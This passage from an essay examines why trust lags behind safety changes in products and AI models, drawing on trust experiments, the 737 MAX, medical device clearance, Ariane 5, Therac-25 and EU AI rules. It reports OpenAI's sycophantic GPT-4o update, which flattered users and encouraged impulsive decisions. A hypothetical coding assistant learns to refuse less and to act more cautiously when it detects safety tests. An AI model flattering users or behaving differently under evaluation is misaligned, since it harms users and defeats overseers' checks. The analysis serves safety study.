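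In the bad-news case, the firm with the best reputation has the most to lose and keeps investing, while a firm with a poor reputation gives up. The reputation level below which a firm gives up can vary, because buyers' expectations can be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect a firm to have given up, it can't rebuild its reputation by quietly doing good work, so giving up becomes its best choice. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that after receiving negative feedback, a seller is more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. This is consistent with sellers giving up once they lose their reputation, although a seller who already planned to leave might have stopped trying before the first complaint.

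Safety seems to be mostly a bad-news case, since people hear about batteries that explode and not about those that work. Buyers therefore have a reason to trust a famous maker, which has the most to lose from a failure. But this holds only if low quality causes breakdowns fairly soon. If an unsafe product can sell for years without a visible failure, a firm is worth nearly as much with low quality (V_L) as with high quality (V_H), so even the most admired firm has little financial reason to invest in safety.

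It also matters whether only bad products fail. If good products sometimes fail too, buyers who are almost certain that a firm's quality is high will put a failure down to bad luck, so the firm loses little. If they also assumed that the firm was investing, its reputation would stay near the top whether it invested or not. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that when investment is cheap and signals are imperfect in this way, there is an equilibrium in which firms with the highest reputations stop investing.

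The buyers in this model are right on average because they correctly predict which firms invest. When they believe a firm in the bad-news case has stopped investing, its reputation follows the same equation as confidence in the λ and μ model of the previous section. A single firm's reputation can still lag behind its quality, since quality may fall some time before the first breakdown. Buyers would trust firms too much on average only if they were wrong about investment.

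Suppose a firm with a high-quality product secretly stops investing. After 20 months on average, a shock makes the product low-quality, and the product then takes another two months on average to break down. The firm saves about 22 months of investment costs before anyone finds out. Buyers who assume it is still investing will think more and more highly of it throughout, including in the last two months, when the product is already low-quality.

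### How users respond when a model changes

Users hold outdated beliefs about the systems they use, and this can do harm even when the system has improved. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which hired online workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead compute the answer, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

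Halfway through the 150 boxes, the researchers replaced the adviser, Marvin, with a version that was right 85% of the time. Workers did better than before if the new version made errors only where the old one had, such as on small blue squares. If it made errors on boxes that the old version had got right, they did worse than a group whose Marvin had never changed. The new version was the better adviser by itself, since accepting all its verdicts would have earned a cent a box, but these workers trusted it on boxes it now got wrong.

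Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces such updates. They trained one model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples and another from 5,000. The second was more accurate overall, but it was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. A doctor who had learned when to believe the first model would have had to learn this again for the second. Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors during training, which reduces accuracy only slightly at first but more as the penalty increases.

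People struggle more when the advice itself gets worse. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues in which the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 rounds. Players chose a good move 70% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 21% in the next five, and 33% in the last five. The moves they picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from following it. Of the 48 players whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse individually, only 8% got back to within a tenth of their earlier level by the end.

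How far should a single result change someone's mind? Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's answers with Bayes' rule. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar correction, travel planning and answering questions about images. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. After each round, participants learned whether it had been right and estimated its chance of being right in the next one. If someone begins with an estimate p and gives it the weight of S past observations, then after c successes and f failures the estimate should be

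(Sp + c) / (S + c + f)

Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same authors, found that 67% of the estimates hadn't moved at all, while the rest moved nearly the full distance. The paper warns that an unchanged estimate may hide a small change of mind, and that people round their answers or get tired, so the results may not mean that they ignore most evidence and occasionally take it in all at once.

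The formula can itself produce a long lag because it assumes that the AI's accuracy is fixed. Suppose someone has seen an assistant give 190 right answers out of 200, and then an update cuts its accuracy to 50%. After 20 more answers, half of them wrong, the formula puts its accuracy at 200/220, or 91%. A person who lowers their estimate by half as much would still put it at 93%. The more past successes someone has seen, the less each new failure lowers the estimate. This fits the argument in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) that "update opacity", users' inability to see how an update has changed a model's reasoning, is most acute for people who already know the system well and are confident in it.

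Anyone who knows that the system has changed should give its old successes less weight, but a warning may not be enough to make them do so. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports a study in which 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a simple grid game. The researchers then offered most of them an updated agent chosen to fit the corrections, and warned participants that updates could make the agent worse. Some participants watched the old and new agents play the board they had just corrected. When the update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, these people chose correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Others watched the two agents play the board where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 73% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. A customer who tries an update on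 a few familiar questions is in much the same position as the first group.

### Missing feedback and complacency

The chess players and box sorters could learn from their results. Most people who ask an AI for advice can't check it so easily, because they ask about things they don't already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the researchers had instructed the AI to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

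In experiments, people's trust in an AI tended to start high and fell only when they had evidence of its errors. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they trusted the helpful AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. In one experiment, even after four corrected errors, the consistently wrong AI still talked 61% of participants out of their original answer to the last question, on which they had felt least sure. The consistently wrong AI was unreliable from the start, so the results don't directly measure how long trust lasts after a good system gets worse. But someone whose good assistant had become unreliable would need the same feedback to find out.

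People also look less carefully at systems that have worked well, which automation researchers call complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people operate a simulated cockpit while an automatic system monitored the engines. Operators missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. When they had no other tasks, they had little difficulty detecting failures. This suggests that complacency is partly a decision, and often a sensible one, about where people direct their attention.

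Trust also makes the record look better, because people who trust a system check it less. If a clerk at the shop used to check every refund Osprey made and now checks one in ten, she will report about 90% fewer errors even though Osprey has not improved. Her manager may take the drop as a reason to check even less. In terms of the rule of three, trust lowers d, the share of failures that anyone notices, so each month added to the record is weaker evidence of safety.

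Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong AI advice. Liu also reanalysed an experiment on 223 people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology. On the five cases where the AI's advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51% before they saw the advice to 44% afterwards. In a separate experiment, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but did not improve their decisions when the AI's advice was misleading.

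### Why organizations are slow to check again

An organization could correct for this by scheduling its own checks, but several ordinary practices make that less likely. Suppose the shop's parent company keeps a list of approved suppliers and added Osprey's developer in January. Employees can choose a supplier from the list without justifying the choice, but they have to make a case for removing one. The approval also probably names the company or the product, not the build of 12 January. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), the model that compliance documents refer to may not be the one customers receive.

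Checking again also costs money, and the benefit is spread over many customers. If a thorough test of Osprey costs £20,000 and 500 shops would each save £1,000 by knowing the result, the shops would save £500,000 in total, but no single shop would save enough to justify buying the test. The developer could test once for everyone, but it would lose sales if the result were bad. An insurer or a trade association has a better reason to pay, if it can get access to the system.

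Published research can make old evidence look recent. If a team tests a model in January, a journal may publish the result in the autumn, a review may cite it the next summer, and a buyers' guide may cite the review the year after. The guide has a recent date and cites a recent source, but its evidence is two years old. Even getting from test to publication is slow for AI, since most of the studies in Iacono's audit covered a model family that already had a successor.

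### Bad reputations that outlast an improvement

The same delays can keep people's opinion of a system low after it has become safer. In the economic model with good news, a firm with a poor reputation may invest and improve its product long before a breakthrough proves it. If buyers learn only from breakdowns, the firm has to wait for them to notice that nothing is going wrong, and people who have stopped using the product won't notice. Slovic gave this as another reason for the asymmetry, since distrust keeps people away from the experiences that might overcome it.

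A poor impression can also carry over to tasks the system does well. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points lower at the end of one task started the next about 3 points lower, even though the AI's accuracy differed between the two tasks. They revised their expectations for the new task, but not completely. Someone who had just watched the AI fail at grammar could therefore underrate it on images, where it was right nine times out of ten.

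Too much distrust is harmful. In an art-judging experiment that Liu reanalysed, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A general habit of rejecting the AI's advice would produce that pattern, and a person with that habit would miss out on more good advice as the AI improved.

Research on older models can prolong a bad reputation. In February 2026, the Axios article *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* described an Oxford University study that found AI often gave wrong health advice. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had pointed out that its participants used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By then OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Another study, led by a Brown University researcher, warned that chatbots acting as therapists could violate professional ethics, but it too relied largely on older models, including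 GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

A reader who applies these findings to the current models may be underrating them, but the article doesn't show that newer models do better, because it gives no results for them on the same tests. The Oxford researchers attributed most of the errors in their study to how users asked their questions, and users don't change when a company replaces a model. A more capable model might ask for the missing details, or it might answer the same poor question more fluently.

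Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, argued in the same article that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies. If developers could dismiss every critical study for testing an old model, outside research would almost never count, since nearly all of it comes out after a newer model does. A fault in an old model is a good reason to ask whether the new one shares it. The developer is usually in the best position to check, by running the study's questions on the new model and publishing the answers.

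## When the system changes but keeps its name

People expect a new version of a product to keep the old one's faults, and they expect it to keep the old one's safety too. Manufacturers, regulators and customers all depend on this expectation, since nobody can examine every release from scratch. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. The old version was safe.
2. The new version differs from it only in small ways.
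3. Small differences do not affect safety.

This argument is often good. An airline that repaints its fleet, for example, does not have to prove again that the aircraft can fly. But any of the argument's premises can be false.

The old version may have earned its safety reputation under weaker rules, or may never have earned it. Legislators who introduce a new safety test usually exempt products already on sale, so a series of versions, each compared with the one before, can begin with a product that nobody tested.

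A tester who compares each release only with the one before it can miss a large total change. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations, and each new release raises that rate by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting one such rise at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1.6 million conversations with each version. Hardly anyone would run that many, so every release would pass as no worse than the last. After twenty releases, the assistant would give harmful answers nearly seven times as often as the original. A tester who compared it with the original would usually detect the difference with about 2,000 conversations per version.

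Small changes can also do harm in combination. A release with k changes contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs of changes, so ten changes make 45 pairs. A tester who checks the changes one at a time checks none of these pairs. A change can also make an old, untouched part dangerous by giving it a new function. Littlewood and his co-authors proved that even if every change is an improvement, carrying over the old version's record can make an assessor too optimistic.

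### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967. On 8 March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX by amending the certificate of the earlier 737s instead of issuing a new one. Two MAX aircraft crashed over the next two years or so, killing all 346 people on board.

The 737 had a good reputation that a new version could inherit, and Boeing had delivered more than 9,000 of the planes by 2011. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. It decided to fit new engines to the 737 instead in 2011, when American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. An industry analyst estimated that a new design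 would cost about $10 billion and that new engines would cost $3 billion.

Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer amending an aircraft's certificate must normally make sure that whatever it changes, and whatever those changes affect, meets the latest regulations. Unaffected areas can stay under older ones. The manufacturer can ask for an exception where meeting the latest rule would add little safety or be impractical. Boeing's 2012 application for the MAX listed 201 significant changes. The FAA agreed that the MAX was a significant change to the aircraft as a whole, so the latest rules applied unless Boeing could justify an exception.

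Boeing obtained an exception for the 737's system that warns pilots of faults. Airliners certified since 1982 have commonly had a central display that helps the crew decide which alert to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's older alerts would not meet the current rule. The company planned to persuade the FAA that the cost of complying was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and warned that compliance would also significantly affect pilot training. The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts think a modern display might have reduced the confusion on both flights that crashed.

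#### How the new software escaped full review

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. MCAS activated based on a reading from just one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

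Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of the existing speed trim system. After a meeting in May 2013, a Boeing employee wrote that emphasizing MCAS's novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing did not hide the software, but objects to how Boeing described it. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that, because of that description, the FAA did not emphasize MCAS in its work.

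The software then changed while the approval was under way. Boeing had designed it for steep turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote in a covering letter to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". His team, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to match, so some of the evidence for the approval described an earlier version of the software. Parts of the design and its assumptions also came from an earlier aircraft and had not been checked well enough for this one.

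The sensor shows why a review also needs to cover parts that haven't changed. The MAX had the same angle sensors as the previous 737, and none of the changes affected how they worked, so the process treated them as an unaffected area. The older aircraft had no MCAS for a false reading to trigger, but on the MAX a false reading could make the software push the nose down repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators examine both the areas a change affects and the areas "affecting a change".

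Boeing also relied on pilots to correct any malfunction. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow about four seconds before responding to a fault, one to recognize it and three to react, and manufacturers assumed ordinary crews would respond in the same time. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer by just over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The review team found no studies supporting the four-second figure, and airline pilots in a NASA study had taken substantially longer. In its hazard analysis, Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. Most pilots could not have prepared for it, since Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft operating manual. As a result, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully know what the software did.

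#### The crashes and the inquiries

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but the order did not mention MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, but in January 2019 it still argued that it had valid reasons for leaving the system out of the manuals. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar sequence, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

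The length of the lag depends on which claim we measure. The claim that the MAX was safe never had adequate support, so it was baseless rather than outdated. But passengers and airlines also relied on a broader belief that 737s were safe, which was based on the older versions. For anyone who boarded a MAX, that belief lost its support when the aircraft entered service in May 2017. Passengers and airlines kept relying on it for 22 months, the last four and a half of them after a crash.

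The two inquiries agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule worked only for separate changes, not for cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or pilots' responses. It recommended that regulators assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The House staff were harsher on both organizations, citing production pressure, Boeing's lack of transparency, and an FAA too close to the company it supervised. They also argued that the rules are defective if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months.

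Approval by amendment made the MAX's faults easier to miss, but the same overstretched people might also have missed them in a full review for a new certificate. The review team believed that if FAA specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a closer analysis and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' other controls. A new certificate would have made that more likely. But Boeing's 787 was a new design, and the FAA still had to ground it in January 2013 after battery fires. Investigators of those fires also found weak oversight and flawed safety assumptions.

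Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and must report later changes to it. The act also required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended certificates. From December 2022, it barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. The deadline would have applied to two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but Congress exempted them that same month, on condition that the MAX fleet received other safety improvements. One safety argument for the exemption is that pilots who move between versions benefit from seeing the same alerts, though this again relies on the new versions' resemblance to earlier ones.

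### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Most medical devices that need US review reach the market through the "510(k)" pathway, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer usually does not have to run a clinical trial.

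The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, and the chain can go back to a device sold before May 1976, when Congress introduced the system. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one hip implant, which its maker recalled in 2010, through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades.

A recall does not disqualify a device from serving as a predicate. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, a study in the medical journal JAMA, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) identified all 156 devices cleared through the pathway that were under a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They then traced the predicates of these devices and any later devices that had used the recalled devices as predicates.

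| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Recalled devices with an earlier Class I recall of their own | 44 of 156 (28%) |
| Recalled devices whose predicate had a Class I recall | 56 of the 127 with a traceable predicate (44%) |
| Recalled devices that had served as predicate for another device with a Class I recall | 50 of the 104 used as predicates (48%) |

These percentages describe recalled devices, so they don't show how often the pathway fails. The researchers also compared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall with matched devices whose predicates did not. Devices in the first group were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

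Inherited faults can't be assumed to explain all of that. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and matching may not remove the whole difference. A recall may also concern a manufacturing error that the next device does not share. But even if a recalled predicate only indicates a risky type of device, it is a reason to look harder at the new one. In September 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

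### An AI update that passed its tests

An airliner's manufacturer takes years to replace a model, but OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in about a year and kept the name each time. The last update, in April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened. To make an update, the company tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them. This update included changes to how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier chats and more recent data. One adjustment rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that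 together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Judging changes separately is the same weakness that the aviation reviewers found in the Changed Product Rule.

The combined model went through several checks before release:

- **Automated tests** of abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they did not cover a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones.
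- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

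The user trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because people tend to like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could have scored better. With more participants, OpenAI could have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it still would have learned little about whether the model was good for them.

The lag was short. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It helped that flattery is visible in ordinary conversation and that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A fault that appeared only in rare conversations, or that users could not recognize, might have lasted much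 longer.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned volunteer trials before some releases. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

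### Changes that nobody announces

Users who don't know about an update can't decide whether to test again. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known early attempt to measure such changes from outside, though it is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The paper's first version had tested only prime numbers and reported a fall from 98% to 2%. Critics pointed out that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "composite", so the figures showed a change in its usual answer, not a lost ability. The change still affected anyone whose software depended on the earlier behavior.

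The configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected in 2026 show that something changed, but not what changed. A customer who wants to know whether a change matters has to regularly run a fixed set of test questions drawn from actual use. These tests will detect only the kinds of change that the questions cover.

### Models that learn in use

With most models, a customer can at least assume that the version stays fixed between updates. Developers train a model, freeze its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), test it and release it, and conversations with users don't change those parameters. A model that uses continual learning, however, keeps changing its parameters while people use it, so it starts to differ from the tested version the first time they change.

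The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and knows only a limited amount about exploiting software flaws. Then it learns from its users, and three things could happen over the next six months:

- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
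- Users object when it refuses a request. Most have good reasons, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and it refuses less often.
- It learns to recognize the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test, and behaves more cautiously when it meets them.

This can happen without an attacker or a decision by the developer. Later learning changes the same parameters that were trained to make the model refuse dangerous requests, so it can overwrite that training.

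Repeated testing may not be enough, because a model that learns from its conversations may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The initiative suggests other measures, such as keeping a log of what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold its safety training. Developers could also limit how far a model may drift in total from the version that evaluators tested. This matters because if they limited each week's drift instead, a long series of small changes could get through, like the twenty releases of the assistant above.

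As of January 2026, the initiative thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. But a system can drift without it. A model that stores notes about a user will treat that user differently over time, even though its parameters are frozen. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. This drift is easier to reverse than a change to the parameters, because the developer or user can delete the notes, while nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a single bad lesson from a model's parameters.

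### Europe's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has written the argument from resemblance into its code of practice for advanced AI. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies to models that could pose "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A developer is excused from some of its duties if it shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on one of these risks.

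A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report, unless the model was on the market before the chapter came out. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, which the code presumes for a developer's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

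The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It has no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

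The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion in the report it gives the AI Office. It must still assess the model's risks itself and report serious incidents. These are the duties that fall away:

| Duty | Most models under the chapter | "Similarly safe or safer" models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
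| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Required, with some exceptions | Not required if the rule covers every risk identified |
| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The case for the rule is that repeating an assessment uses up scarce expertise. Under the code, 20 working days is a suitable period for most evaluations, and few outsiders are qualified to carry them out. The chairs who led the drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the EU's computing threshold within a few years. If evaluators had to examine every slightly altered copy, they would have less time for models with new abilities. Developers might also put off releasing a safer version if it meant repeating the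 assessment. The benchmark condition excludes the most worrying cases, since a model clearly more capable than every reference model cannot qualify.

The rule also has a protection that the American medical device pathway lacks. If a reference model no longer qualifies, a developer relying on it has six months to find another or take on the full set of duties. Under the American pathway, a recalled device can still serve as a predicate.

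The rule's weaknesses follow from the three premises. Because older models are exempt, a reference model need not have passed the code's assessment, much as the first predicates had not passed the FDA's. Its developer only has to have no reasonable grounds for thinking it dangerous, and that may be true only because the developer did not look carefully.

Ability benchmarks are also a weak guide to how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's April update might well have met the benchmark condition, setting aside whether sycophancy counts as a systemic risk. The company had not measured sycophancy, so it could not have declared a known difference in it, though the testers' unease might have counted as grounds for doubt. The condition about known differences works only if developers look for them, and the rule removes the outsiders most likely to find what the developer missed.

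CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, criticized the code for requiring public summaries only when a model might pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and even then only where necessary. People outside the AI Office may therefore be unable to check the comparison that exempted a developer from publishing.

Finally, small gains in ability can add up. A model that qualifies under the rule still goes through the developer's own risk assessment, and nothing in the conditions appears to stop it from becoming the reference for the next model. If each model can be slightly more capable than its reference, the last one could be considerably more capable than the only one outsiders examined. The Commission could prevent this by requiring every reference model to have been fully tested by independent evaluators. Developers could still release a safer version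 of such a model without repeating the independent tests.

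## When the system is put to a new use

A system can become unsafe without any change to its code when it is used in different conditions from those in which it was tested. Those conditions include its inputs, the equipment attached to it and the people watching it. A customer who refuses every update to avoid untested changes still faces this risk.

### Ariane 5 and a limit that no longer held

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

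Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran practically the same software as those on Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

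While it ran, the alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. A larger number causes an overflow error. The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause this error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the velocity variable, were each either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4 the velocity variable stayed within its limit because the rocket couldn't gain enough horizontal speed in 40 seconds to exceed it, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

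About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number overflowed in the backup unit, which shut itself down as its specification required. The active unit failed in the same way a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, swinging the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The backup would have helped if a random fault had disabled one unit, but both units failed because they shared the same false assumption.

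Engineers had tested the units rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 demanded. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification, so nobody tested a unit on that flight path. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the real units. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and tests. It also thought every critical device should come with a declaration of its limits (in effect, a list of validity conditions), which would have exposed the mismatch.

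The engineers had reason to be cautious about changing working software, since a change can introduce new faults. But in its new use, the unchanged code ran under different conditions from those in which it had worked.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) showed that part of the danger had gone unnoticed in an earlier machine.

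The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had worked with a French company on two predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were existing machines with a computer added for convenience. The Therac-20 kept independent circuits for monitoring the beam and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL used software for more of this protection and chose not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. The programmer started from the Therac-6 software, and the Therac-25 also reused some Therac-20 routines, apparently without the quality assurance manager's knowledge.

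The Therac-20 had the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks stopped the error from injuring anyone, so nobody recognized it until after the Therac-25 accidents. In terms of the rule of three, the interlocks cut the share of software failures that people noticed to almost zero. Safe treatments on the Therac-20 were therefore good evidence about the software and interlocks together, but very weak evidence about the software alone.

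AECL's March 1983 safety analysis did not fill this gap. It excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and noted that software does not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion but gave no justification.

This confidence persisted after the first accidents. In June 1985 a patient in Georgia told the technician that the machine had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. In February 1986 AECL wrote to a clinic in Washington state that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had investigated one in Ontario the previous summer. The next month, a patient in Tyler received an overdose. The clinic looked for an electrical fault, found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient, and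 this time the investigation found a software problem.

The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but another patient received an overdose in January 1987. In February, 20 months after the first known accident, US and Canadian regulators finally told AECL to advise its customers against routine use. The redesign that followed included hardware safeguards against software errors.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on one coding error, because fixing each flaw as it appeared had not made the machine safe. They write that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

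### What Waymo's crash record covers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published a much better record than AECL ever had. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
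| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

On these figures, Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

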